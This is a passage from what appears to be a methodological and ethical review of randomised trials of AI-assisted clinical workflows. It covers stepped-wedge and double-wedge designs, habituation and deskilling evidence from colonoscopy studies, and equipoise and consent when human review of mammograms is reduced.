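VITAL-MD has the same four sequences and five periods as the schedule at the start of this section, with one hospital in each sequence. Its main model contains a single treatment effect. With the planned 350 high-risk patients per hospital and period and an intracluster correlation of 0.01, Halkiewicz and Alexeev's formula gives weights of about 0.97, 0.30, −0.08 and −0.18. These weights are approximate because the formula is for continuous outcomes and the trial's outcome is yes-or-no. If the alerts prevented 1, 2, 3 and 4 cardiac arrests per 100 high-risk patients in their first, second, third and fourth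 periods of use, as staff learned to respond, the average benefit would be 2.5 but the model's estimate would be about 0.6. If staff instead grew tired of the alerts, the model would overestimate the benefit.

LuAna's main model includes a term for time since roll-out, and the AI will stay unchanged throughout the trial. Including this term is the better choice, although nine cities will give an imprecise estimate of how the effect changes over that time. There were also practical reasons to roll out in batches, because only 3 of 13 centres were ready in November 2025, two months before data collection began. In VITAL-MD, each hospital has one month's notice and a seven-day transition period. The analysis also adjusts for the number of staff physicians and bed occupancy, which helps if staffing happens to change at a step, but four hospitals provide little information for separating the effect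 of staffing from that of the intervention.

#### Results from Wisconsin

The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises the results of the only completed trial of the four. With the software, clinicians' scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points (*p* < 0.001), and they spent 0.36 fewer hours (about 22 minutes) a day on documentation. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points. The review classes this as not significant although *p* was 0.04, presumably because the investigators used a stricter threshold to allow for testing more than one outcome. Afshar and Baumann (2026) disclose in their lecture *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the software company did not fund the work.

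The clinicians knew whether they had the software, and those still waiting in the last wave knew that colleagues already had it. Disappointment could have lowered their well-being scores and made the software look better. A parallel trial of similar software would share this weakness, but it would have a control group until the end. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) shows that such a trial is feasible. It randomised 238 physicians to three parallel groups, two of which used different AI products.

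### If the control were a fixed human-AI workflow

All four trials introduce software where there was none, so none compares adaptive allocation with a fixed human-AI workflow. VITAL-MD comes closest to testing allocation. Before the switch, a conventional warning score determines which patients the hospital's rapid response team should review, and DeepCARS then replaces that score. The investigators set each hospital's threshold to produce about as many alerts as before, so the trial compares two allocation rules with a similar workload. Both are adaptive workflows by the definitions used here.

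To test adaptive allocation against a static baseline with AI, the invented service would start every hospital with two radiologists who both see the AI's advice on every scan. At its randomly chosen date, each hospital would begin using the rule to remove the second reader from low-review cases. Only the number of readers would change, while the software, display and reading order would stay the same.

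In such a trial, each hospital would have two exposure times, one for the AI advice and one for the allocation rule. Radiologists still learning to use the advice improve from month to month in both conditions. If all hospitals introduce the advice on the same day and their staff learn at the same rate, the model's period effects account for this improvement. If they introduce it at different times, the model needs a separate term for months of experience with the advice. The simplest precaution is to start the advice everywhere and wait several months before the first hospital switches to the rule.

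As calculated earlier, the stricter margin means the trial would also need about five times as many women as one against double reading without AI, even before allowing for clustering.

The case for a stepped wedge would be weaker, however. The main practical reason to stagger a roll-out is that installing software and training staff takes months and is hard to undo. Once a hospital has the AI, it can change from fixed to adaptive review by switching on a rule, and can switch it off the next day. Investigators could then randomise clinic days or alternate the two arrangements at each hospital, which would give them a control group in every month of the trial. A stepped wedge would remain useful mainly where the hospital also reorganises its staffing around the rule, for instance by giving radiologists' time to another service, because it cannot reverse that change so quickly.

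## Measuring habituation and loss of skill

A radiologist may read scans differently after six months under an allocation rule than in her first week, and differently again if the hospital returns to full double reading. In Wang and Baiocchi's review, only 51 of 274 trials of algorithm assistance (19%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or persisted after people lost access to it.

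The count is approximate. The AI research tool Elicit searched for and screened the studies, and one person checked the data it extracted, correcting 36 entries on this question alone. The 274 trials include 21 non-randomised ones in which people did every task first without help and then with it. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used invented cases. The median number of decisions per person was 28, which leaves little time for habits to form.

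### Four effects of repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects by comparing what people would achieve in a given period with different histories of help from an algorithm. Let *Y*(past, present) be the average outcome in that period, where 1 means with the algorithm's help and 0 means without it. For example, *Y*(1,0) is the outcome if people had help in every earlier period but not in this one. In the table's invented example, doctors diagnose 80% of patients correctly if they have never had help, 86% when they first get it, 83% if they have always had it, and 76% when they have just lost it.

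| Effect | Definition | What it measures | Example, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, τ | *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,0) | Always having help, compared with never having it | 83 − 80 = +3 |
| Immediate, δ | *Y*(0,1) − *Y*(0,0) | Getting help for the first time | 86 − 80 = +6 |
| Habituation, Δ | *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,1) | Being used to help, compared with being new to it | 83 − 86 = −3 |
| Skilling, λ | *Y*(1,0) − *Y*(0,0) | Losing help, compared with never having had it | 76 − 80 = −4 |

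The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because *Y*(0,1) cancels:

δ + Δ = [*Y*(0,1) − *Y*(0,0)] + [*Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,1)] = *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,0) = τ.

Most trials report only τ. A τ of 3 points could be an immediate gain of 6 that has since halved, or an immediate loss of 2 followed by a gain of 5 from experience. The benefit may disappear soon after the trial ends in the first case and keep growing in the second. The signs of the three effects can combine in six ways.

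| δ | Δ | τ | A possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | The AI's marks help at once, and radiologists learn which marks to trust |
| + | − | + | Radiologists search less carefully over time, but the marks still help overall |
| + | − | − | Radiologists come to copy more of the AI's mistakes than it prevents |
| − | − | − | The display causes mistakes, and radiologists then also stop checking it |
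| − | + | + | The display distracts radiologists until they have learned to use it |
| − | + | − | Radiologists are still learning, and the display does more harm than good so far |

If AI advice is harmful at first and useful later, Wang and Baiocchi recommend practice on realistic cases before live use, or a simpler display. If the benefit fades, they recommend refresher training or offering advice only on cases where it is likely to help.

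The same quantities separate habituation from other changes over time. Suppose the global effect falls from 6 points in the first month to 1 point in the sixth. If people who first get the algorithm in the sixth month gain 4 points, habituation accounts for 3 points of the fall (1 − 4 = −3). The other 2 points come from changes that would have occurred anyway, such as a different mix of patients.

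#### Telling automation bias from alert fatigue

A benefit can fade because people follow the algorithm too readily (automation bias) or stop paying attention to it (alert fatigue). To tell these apart, analysts can measure how often people yield, meaning that they would have disagreed with the algorithm but follow it after seeing its advice. If nobody rejects an answer merely because the algorithm gave it, the share of decisions in which people yield equals the rise in agreement between people and the algorithm when advice is shown. To measure that rise, analysts also need to run the algorithm, with its output hidden, on cases that people decide without advice.

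Suppose doctors facing a yes-or-no decision at first yield to the algorithm in 20% of cases, and the algorithm is right in 75% of those. For every 100 times they yield, they correct 75 mistakes and make 25 new ones, so the immediate effect is 20% × 0.5, or 10 percentage points. Six months later they yield in 30% of cases, but the algorithm is right in only 60% of those, so the global effect is 30% × 0.2, or 6 points. The habituation effect is therefore 6 − 10 = −4 points. This pattern suggests automation bias, because doctors yield more often and gain less each time, whereas with alert fatigue they would yield less often.

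### The stepped double-wedge design

An ordinary stepped-wedge trial cannot measure the skilling effect because nobody in it stops using the new arrangement. Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose a "double wedge", in which some people start using the arrangement and others stop, both at staggered times. One more group uses it throughout, and another never does. With three periods and 100 decision-makers, their formula gives the following groups.

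| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never assisted | Off | Off | Off | 22 |
| Always assisted | On | On | On | 19 |
| Starts in period 2 | Off | On | On | 16 |
| Starts in period 3 | Off | Off | On | 18 |
| Stops in period 2 | On | Off | Off | 11 |
| Stops in period 3 | On | On | Off | 13 |

In period 2, people who will stop receiving assistance in period 3 still count as always assisted, and those who will start then still count as never assisted. The period 2 estimate of each effect therefore uses more people than the group sizes suggest.

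| Effect | Groups compared | People in period 2 | People in period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Always assisted so far and never assisted so far | 32 and 40 | 19 and 22 |
| Immediate | Just started and never assisted so far | 16 and 40 | 18 and 22 |
| Habituation | Always assisted so far and just started | 32 and 16 | 19 and 18 |
| Skilling | Just stopped and never assisted so far | 11 and 40 | 13 and 22 |

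#### How the formula divides 100 people

The formula is approximately minimax, so it keeps the worst-case combined squared error of the four estimates close to the minimum. It uses two sets of weights, *c* for starting groups and *d* for stopping groups, and works backwards from the last period, where both are 1.

1. *c*₂ = [1 + 1/(1 + √(2/3))²]^(−1/2) = 1.303^(−1/2) = 0.876.
2. *d*₂ = [1 + 1/(1 + √(1/2))²]^(−1/2) = 1.343^(−1/2) = 0.863.
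3. The never-assisted group has 100 divided by 1 + √(2/3)(*c*₂/*d*₂) + √(2/3)(*c*₂ + 1) + √(1/3)(*c*₂/*d*₂)(*d*₂ + 1). The four terms are 1, 0.829, 1.532 and 1.092, which add up to 4.453, so the group has 22.46 people.
4. The always-assisted group has 0.829 × 22.46 = 18.62.
5. Each starting group has √(2/3) × *c* × 22.46, or 16.06 in period 2 and 18.34 in period 3.
6. Each stopping group has √(1/2) × *d* × 18.62, or 11.36 in period 2 and 13.16 in period 3.

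The rounded numbers add up to 99, so the hundredth person can join the never-assisted group, which is the comparison group for three of the four effects.

The extra groups make the global effect less precise. In period 3, only 41 people contribute to it, so its variance is about two and a half times as large as in a trial that assigned 50 people to each arm throughout. The 27 people who switched in period 2 contribute to none of the four estimates in period 3. Longer trials need more groups, with 2*T* groups for *T* periods.

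### Comparison with randomising each decision

Investigators randomised individual decisions in 52 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed. This can bias the result in the way Raji and Liu describe for the Dane County trial. Wang and Baiocchi calculate this bias for three patterns of behaviour. Like Raji and Liu, they make assumptions about how people respond to exposure, but they also track whether the final decision is right.

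In the table, *p* is the share of decisions with help, μ is the algorithm's accuracy, and *b* is how strongly exposure changes people's agreement with the algorithm. The example uses *p* = 0.5, μ = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2.

| Pattern | Effect of exposure | Bias in a long trial | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias | People agree with the algorithm more, whether it is right or wrong | −(1 − *p*)(2μ − 1)*b* | −8 points |
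| Growing alert fatigue | People agree with it less after seeing its mistakes | +(1 − *p*)(2μ − 1)(1 − μ)*b* | +0.8 points |
| Calibrated reliance | People agree with it more when it is right and less when it is wrong | −(1 − *p*)*b* | −10 points |

All three formulas include 1 − *p* because a person who gets help in half of her cases develops only half of the habit. The bias from alert fatigue is small because an accurate algorithm makes few mistakes for people to notice. For an algorithm better than chance, this bias is largest at an accuracy of 75%, where it would be 1.25 points in this example.

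The first result depends on the model's assumption that people are equally likely to agree with the algorithm whether it is right or wrong. Under that assumption, they can never be more accurate than the algorithm, and following it more often always improves their decisions, so a trial that randomises decisions understates the benefit. Hospitals worry about automation bias because radiologists may stop catching mistakes they would once have caught. If habituation does harm in this way, randomising decisions would overstate the benefit instead. All three models assume that the skilling effect is zero, so they do not cover deskilling.

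The double wedge avoids these biases but has more random error. Wang and Baiocchi combine bias and random error in the root mean squared error, a measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the truth. They use simulations to find the number of decision-makers above which the double wedge's estimate is closer to the true global effect.

| Pattern | *b* = 0.05 | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
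| Growing automation bias | 3,678 | 833 | 175 |
| Growing alert fatigue | Not reached | Not reached | 5,827 |
| Calibrated reliance | 1,247 | 260 | Closer at every size tested |

The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. For a trial of that size, randomising decisions would usually give the better estimate of the global effect, despite its bias, on a measure that treats bias and random error as equally harmful. In a non-inferiority trial, however, bias is the greater danger. Randomising decisions also cannot estimate the other three effects without strong assumptions about how people behave.

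### Applying the design to adaptive workflows

Investigators can test adaptive allocation by treating the adaptive workflow as "on" and the static baseline as "off". As in the stepped-wedge version, radiologists in the hypothetical service would see the same AI advice in both conditions, and only the number of readers would change.

The habituation effect then measures how radiologists change after months of being the only reader of most scans. The skilling effect measures how well they read when the hospital returns to full double reading, which matters if it has to switch off a faulty rule. Measuring how they would read if the AI itself failed requires separate sessions without AI, because they have AI advice in both conditions.

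Wang and Baiocchi assume one decision per period, but a hospital would probably use periods of a month or a quarter. Anything radiologists learn or forget during their first month would then count as part of the immediate effect. The design also relies on three assumptions that are less plausible under an adaptive workflow.

Wang and Baiocchi assume that colleagues do not influence each other, but radiologists talk, share queues and read the same scans. A hospital with six groups of radiologists would also have to find every second reader within the right group. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites when colleagues influence each other, but with 30 hospitals and three periods, the smallest group would have only three hospitals.

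They also assume a fixed algorithm. If each hospital's algorithm instead learns from its own cases, a hospital that has used the workflow for a year has both radiologists with more experience of it and a better-trained algorithm than a hospital that has just started. The estimated habituation effect then combines the two differences. If all hospitals share one algorithm, experienced and new users have the same version at any given time, but the experienced users may still have habits from earlier versions.

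The third assumption is that everyone sees the same mix of cases. Randomisation normally ensures this, but an allocation rule changes the mix after randomisation. In the invented service, readings of scans with cancer fall only from 1,200 to 1,140 a year, so radiologists practise almost as much on cancers but 30% less on normal scans. If each radiologist's detection rate were the outcome, it would rise simply because a larger share of her scans now contain cancer.

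This problem affects the global and immediate effects, which compare people working under different arrangements. Analysts can avoid it by counting the cancers found among all scans that enter each arm, whoever reads them. The habituation effect compares two groups under the adaptive workflow, and the skilling effect compares two groups under the static baseline. The cases within each comparison are therefore similar as long as managers distribute them in the same way. Investigators can track each radiologist's skill as she switches between arrangements by giving everyone the same sample of stored scans with known diagnoses, although people may read more carefully if they recognise a test.

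Rare outcomes make the skilling effect hard to measure. Suppose a trial has 100 radiologists who each read 2,500 scans a quarter, 15 of them with cancer. In the third quarter, the 13 radiologists who have just stopped see 195 cancers, and the 22 who never started see 330. Even if all the radiologists are equally skilled and detect about three in four cancers, the confidence interval extends almost 8 percentage points on either side of the estimate, so the trial could easily miss a loss of 5 points.

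### Evidence that AI use causes deskilling

Deskilling is the loss of an ability that people once had. Medical research on deskilling has concentrated on colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The main measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

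#### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres then switched the AI on or off at random from day to day. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

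| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI exposure caused the whole change, the skilling effect was −6.0 points and the global effect was −3.1. Yet a trial comparing days with and without AI after its introduction would have shown a gain of 2.9 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the trials' control groups also used AI. Comparisons with EDITH's control days could overstate the benefit for the same reason.

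The evidence that AI caused the fall is weak, because the days were randomised only after AI was introduced. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argued that the heavier workload could explain the result. He doubted that doctors averaging over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might instead have changed their habits.

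A heavier workload would have lowered detection on both kinds of day, and both rates were below the earlier 28.4%. All four centres introduced AI within three weeks of each other, so no group worked through the same winter without it. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the workload. Including a never-assisted group, as in the double wedge, could have made this possible.

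*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats another objection, that the study's secondary outcomes did not fall significantly. This is less convincing than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, which nearly matches the 21% relative fall in the detection rate. Advanced adenomas were found no less often, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a large change.

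In a letter published under the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a different interpretation. They think doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may practise spotting them less and attend more to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The original study did not measure how doctors divided their attention, so it has no direct evidence of such a shift. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating.

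#### Studies that found no deskilling

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use. The outcome was the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed | Odds ratio, after compared with before (95% confidence interval) |
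|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Pedersen and colleagues found neither deskilling nor lasting improvement. But the interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is almost as large as the fall in Poland. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A temporary decline among the Norwegian doctors could therefore have faded during the last phase. All 13 doctors went through the phases in the same order, and the inexperienced ones took well over a year, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling.

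A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their performance in examinations without AI. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors with high detection rates at the start improved, while those with low rates neither improved nor declined. The editorial calls this the first robust evidence against deskilling, which is too strong for a single-centre study whose team included the software's developers. Pedersen and colleagues note that skills could also change for other reasons over three years. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but it studied only six doctors.

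#### Experiments outside medicine

Short experiments can randomise exposure. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 354 people to solve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used the AI did worse on these and were less persistent. The experiment measures the skilling effect almost directly, but only over a single session. People who have just lost an assistant may also do worse because they make less effort, not because they have lost skill.

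People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. *Brainrot* (2026) cites a study of 52 people in which Shen and Tamkin found that novice programmers with access to AI had weaker understanding and debugging ability. An allocation rule could create a similar problem for trainee radiologists if it removed the routine scans from which they learn what normal looks like.

Performance with AI poorly predicts performance without it. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), predictions based on people's performance with AI overestimated their later unaided performance by 0.22 correct answers a minute. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 among those who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so the difference may be because weaker solvers asked more often.

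#### Using AI-off sessions to measure skill

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The practice sessions could also provide trial data. If the hospital chooses the session dates at random, and another group of radiologists has never used the AI, the difference between the two groups' unaided performance on the same scans estimates the effect of the AI itself on skill.

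Measuring unaided performance over several consecutive sessions would help to separate lost skill from changed habits. If performance returns to normal within days, radiologists had probably become less attentive, and a short warm-up before unaided work may be enough. If it stays low for weeks, they may need retraining. The double wedge collects such data, because people who stop using AI in period 2 also work without it in period 3. Wang and Baiocchi's four estimates leave out that second unaided period, so investigators would need to plan the comparison separately.

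## Ethical and legal limits on randomising oversight

Every randomised design described so far lets chance decide how much human review some patients get. Research ethics generally permits this only under equipoise, which is honest uncertainty about which arm is better. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) bases equipoise on uncertainty in the relevant community of experts, so a radiologist who personally prefers two readers can take part in good conscience if well-informed colleagues disagree with her.

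### Why equipoise can hold for one scan and fail for another

In the hypothetical service, where both arms receive AI advice, two radiologists find about 88% of cancers and one finds 80%, so a single reader misses about one more cancer in every twelve. Experts would not know these rates before a trial, but past scans could give them a rough estimate of how many cancers fall in each range of scores. The investigators could give 20 screening specialists these estimates and ask whether a scan in each range needs two readers.

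| Range of scores | Scans a year | Cancers | Extra cancers missed with one reader | Specialists who want two readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 30% | 30,000 | 20 | 1.7 | 2 of 20 |
| Next 30% | 30,000 | 40 | 3.3 | 11 of 20 |
| Highest 40% | 40,000 | 540 | 45 | 20 of 20 |

All of them want two readers for the suspicious scans, where the second reader prevents a miss for about one woman in 900. Nearly all would accept one reader for the scans with the lowest scores, where a second would prevent a miss for one woman in 18,000. They are divided only over the scans in the middle range, where a second reader would prevent a miss for one woman in 9,000.

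Adding a second reader rarely causes a cancer to be missed, so specialists who prefer one reader must have other benefits in mind. These include fewer false alarms for the woman being screened and savings in radiologists' time, which mostly help other patients. Weijer and colleagues accept that a health system trial may have to count effects on people other than the patient. Counting these effects makes equipoise easier to claim, and investigators should say openly when the expected benefit goes to someone else.

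Some scholars doubt that equipoise works for such questions. *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement* (Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 articles that engage with the statement and includes an objection by Horn and colleagues. If an existing policy counts as the standard of care, nobody may test what happens without it. But if weak evidence for a policy is enough for equipoise, almost any trial becomes permissible, even one that removes a real protection. Double reading is a policy of this kind. Assessing equipoise separately for each range of scores partly answers the objection, because doubt about the value of second readings for normal-looking scans then cannot justify removing second readings from suspicious ones.

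Equipoise also depends on the comparator. Specialists can easily be uncertain whether one radiologist with AI does better than two without it. They will be less uncertain if the two radiologists have the same AI, so the comparison that best isolates the effect of allocation is also harder to justify. Equipoise can also fail because the control arm may be the inferior one. After MASAI, an ethics committee could reasonably ask whether double reading without AI still gives control patients good enough care.

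Even when an intervention has worked elsewhere, there may be contextual equipoise, which Gopichandran, Luyckx and colleagues (2016) describe in *Developing the ethics of implementation research in health* as genuine doubt about whether it will work in a particular setting. A hospital with older scanners and fewer radiologists than the Swedish sites could have such doubt about AI triage.

### Randomising only the disputed range

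If equipoise holds only for the middle range, the trial should randomise only there.

1. A frozen version of the AI scores every scan in both arms.
2. Two radiologists read every scan in the lowest 30% and the highest 40%, whichever arm it is in.
3. In the middle range, two radiologists read each scan in the static arm and one reads it in the adaptive arm.
4. The analysts compare the middle range between the arms and check that the other scans had similar results.

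With half of the women in each arm, 15,000 women a year lose their second reader, and the trial causes fewer than 2 extra missed cancers a year. Randomly removing the second reader from half of all scans would cause 25.

The hospital could instead assign one reader to the lowest-scoring cases in both arms, since nearly all the specialists would accept that. The control arm would then also be an adaptive workflow, and the trial would compare two allocation rules. The specialists could also be wrong, so the hospital would need a random audit if it made this change.

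The restricted design gives a less general result, covering only 30% of scans and 40 of the 600 cancers. At full use, its adaptive arm would save 30,000 readings a year instead of 60,000, so the trial would not show how radiologists read under the lighter workload of the complete workflow. A good result in the middle range also would not prove that one reader is safe at lower scores, because although fewer cancers are at stake there, a radiologist who almost never sees one may pay less attention.

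The trial would also need about 88,000 women from the middle range in each arm to rule out 5 extra misses per 30,000 women with 80% power. This figure comes from the earlier formula and assumes that one reader is as safe as two, who together miss about 4.7 of the 40 cancers in this range each year. The service would need almost six years to recruit this many women, so several hospitals would have to take part. They could widen the range later if the first results changed the specialists' views.

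### Whether a stepped-wedge trial is more ethical

Investigators often justify stepped-wedge trials by arguing that every site eventually gets the intervention. In *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials*, Prost, Binik and colleagues (2015) found this justification, together with a prior belief in the intervention's benefit, in 13 of 31 articles. *Outcomes of Implementing in the Real World the Women's Health CoOp Intervention*, a South African report, claims that the design overcomes the ethical problem of denying a control group an intervention already proved effective.

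Promising the workflow to everyone eventually does not by itself justify making some people wait. If it is wrong to withhold an effective intervention from a control group, delaying it needs a further justification, and Prost and colleagues find none. Investigators who know that the workflow helps should not delay it for anyone, and those who do not know may be committing to a rollout that harms everyone.

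The earlier stepped-wedge schedule illustrates how much depends on the presumption of benefit. Each of its eight hospitals reads 25,000 scans per three-month period, for five periods. In the alternative, a parallel trial, four of the hospitals switch after one baseline period. The example assumes that the workflow either raises or lowers the number of missed cancers by 0.25 per 1,000 scans.

| | Stepped wedge | Parallel trial with a baseline period |
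|---|---|---|
| Scans under the adaptive workflow | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Scans under the static baseline | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Extra cancers missed if the workflow harms | 125 | 100 |
| Cancers missed through waiting if it helps | 125 | 150 |

The stepped wedge does better than the parallel trial by 25 cancers if the workflow helps and worse by 25 if it harms. Preferring it on ethical grounds therefore assumes that the workflow helps, which is what the trial is meant to test. It also ends with all eight hospitals using a possibly harmful workflow, compared with four in the parallel trial. If it needs more patients or more time to reach the same precision, as Prost and colleagues warn, it may also keep more people waiting than a parallel trial would.

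The ethical case for randomising the order of a roll-out is stronger when someone else has already decided to adopt the programme. *Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions* argues that randomising the order raises few ethical problems if every site will get the programme anyway and they cannot all get it at once. Some sites have to wait, and a lottery is a fair way to choose them. Prost and colleagues add that control sites in a parallel trial may never get an effective intervention, because the funding often ends with the trial. They also suggest that investigators could monitor results and halt the roll-out before the last sites switch, which requires stopping rules.

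The first reply is sound, but it depends on logistics. Prost and colleagues conclude that the strongest arguments for the stepped-wedge design are logistic and political. They still require equipoise, though the uncertainty may be about the size of the effect or how well the intervention works locally. The logistic argument is often weak for adaptive allocation, since a hospital that already has the AI waits for the allocation rule only because the investigators chose to delay it.

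### Consent from patients

The Ottawa Statement requires informed consent from research participants unless an ethics committee waives it. The committee may do so only if the research would be infeasible without the waiver and poses no more than minimal risk, meaning the risks of daily life, including routine examinations. Weijer and colleagues argue that randomising clusters does not remove the need for consent. A hospital's managers may permit the hospital to join, but they cannot consent on behalf of its patients.

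When a trial only trains or advises clinicians, the statement does not count their patients as participants unless investigators also deal with the patients or collect identifiable data about them. The rationale is that clinicians still have a duty to act in each patient's interests. *Pragmatic Trial Evaluating the Impact of the Anumana Clinical Decision Support Tool* describes ACT-HF, a trial of AI advice on heart failure that recruits clinicians with their consent and has a waiver of consent for patients. This rationale does not extend to adaptive allocation, because the rule removes a radiologist from a particular woman's scan, and that radiologist's duty can then no longer protect her. The statement counts patients as participants in trials that alter health delivery, and an allocation rule fits that description well.

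Researchers running a trial the size of EDITH could plausibly show that individual consent is infeasible, but minimal risk is harder to show. In the middle range of the example, losing the second reader adds a one in 9,000 chance of a missed cancer, and the statement does not explain how to weigh such a small probability against such a grave harm. In the highest range the chance is ten times as large, and few committees would call that minimal. Restricting randomisation to the disputed range therefore also makes a waiver of consent easier to defend.

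Kim and colleagues obtained waivers of individual consent from all four hospitals in VITAL-MD, the Korean trial of cardiac arrest alerts. They argued that seeking consent would be infeasible and could bias the selection of patients, that patients kept access to standard care, and that the alerts were optional and left workflows and doctors' autonomy unchanged. Researchers testing adaptive allocation could also argue that consent is infeasible, but they could not claim to leave the workflow unchanged, because changing it is the intervention.

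#### Opting out

The Ottawa Statement gives no rule on opt-out recruitment. It allows investigators to distribute leaflets after a waiver of consent, but does not count leaflets as informed consent. Opt-outs differ in what they let people refuse. In *Benzodiazepine-Free Cardiac Anesthesia for Reduction of Postoperative Delirium*, a trial of hospital drug policies, patients received a letter that let them keep their data out of the study but did not offer them a different policy. EDITH lets women refuse the AI itself. Only an opt-out like EDITH's gives patients control over their care, so a trial that removes a reader should offer double reading to anyone who asks for it.

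*Identifying ethical issues in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* (Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) reported that an update of the statement was still forthcoming in January 2026. The 2025 review identified 24 gaps, including when opt-out is appropriate and what makes consent infeasible. Among 135 stepped-wedge trials that reported on patient consent, investigators did not obtain it in 55 (41%) and gave no reason in 13 of those.

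#### The case for and against individual consent

The scholarly dispute over consent is mostly about low-risk cluster trials in general, but it applies directly to trials of AI. Selby and Krumholz, whom Goldstein and colleagues quote, argue that requiring individual consent could make important low-risk studies impossible, because these studies need nearly everyone to take part. Rogers and colleagues think that when a trial compares accepted standards of care, it may be enough to inform patients and let them withdraw.

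Some ethicists, however, object to treating an intervention as hospital-level just because the hospital has adopted it as policy. A drug given under hospital policy is still given to individual patients, and interventions delivered to individuals generally require their consent. Weijer and colleagues also resist waiving consent to prevent bias. They suggest altering the consent process instead, for example by not telling participants which arm they are in.

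The argument for informing patients without seeking their consent is strongest where both arms are accepted practice. Where double reading is the norm, one reader with AI is not yet accepted practice, so waiving consent without telling patients would be hard to defend. Letting patients opt out and guaranteeing double reading to those who do is a reasonable compromise for the disputed range. The case for individual consent would be much stronger if the AI cleared scans with no human reader.

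### Clinicians as participants

Radiologists are also participants if the trial changes how they work or collects identifiable data about their performance. Weijer and colleagues require their consent unless a committee waives it. The consent discussion should cover risks to their careers, such as the trial exposing poor performance, and the investigators should normally keep individual results within the research team. A committee may be able to waive consent if the risk is minimal and a whole team switches together, so that nobody could meaningfully refuse.

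Van der Graaf and colleagues argue for weaker protection for clinicians, because professional codes already protect them and they should not easily refuse research that could improve care. Weijer and Taljaard reply that employees keep the right to refuse an experiment, and that research can damage a clinician's reputation. Their reply is particularly strong for adaptive allocation, because a radiologist who reads alone bears full responsibility for a miss, which she would otherwise have shared with a colleague.

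In the 2026 review, 145 stepped-wedge trials reported on consent, but only 32 of them covered consent from health-care providers. Investigators could recruit radiologists before randomisation and let those who decline work only on fixed-oversight days. Managers should not learn who declined, because the statement warns about pressure on people low in a hierarchy.

### Protections that both arms should keep

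Some features of oversight do not belong in the randomised comparison, because hardly any expert believes that patients would be better off without them.

- **The right to override.** A radiologist must be able to reject the AI's output and to request a second reader. Removing this right would require her to act against her own judgement of a patient's interests.
- **A minimum of human review.** The protocol should state the least review that any scan can get, whatever its score. EDITH requires at least one human reader for every image.
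- **Escalation routes.** A woman with symptoms, a scan that the AI cannot read and a suspected software fault all need a route to fuller review that does not depend on the rule.

Investigators can still test different forms of these protections, such as letting people request a second reading with one click or by phone, and they should record every use of them.

Researchers can still study workflows that fall below a minimum level of human review. AITIC could test an AI that cleared scans alone because double reading continued alongside it. With this kind of protection, researchers could move towards live randomisation in stages.

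1. **Retrospective test.** The investigators run the rule on stored scans with known diagnoses. No patient's care changes, so they do not need equipoise. They go on only if few cancers fall among the low-review cases.
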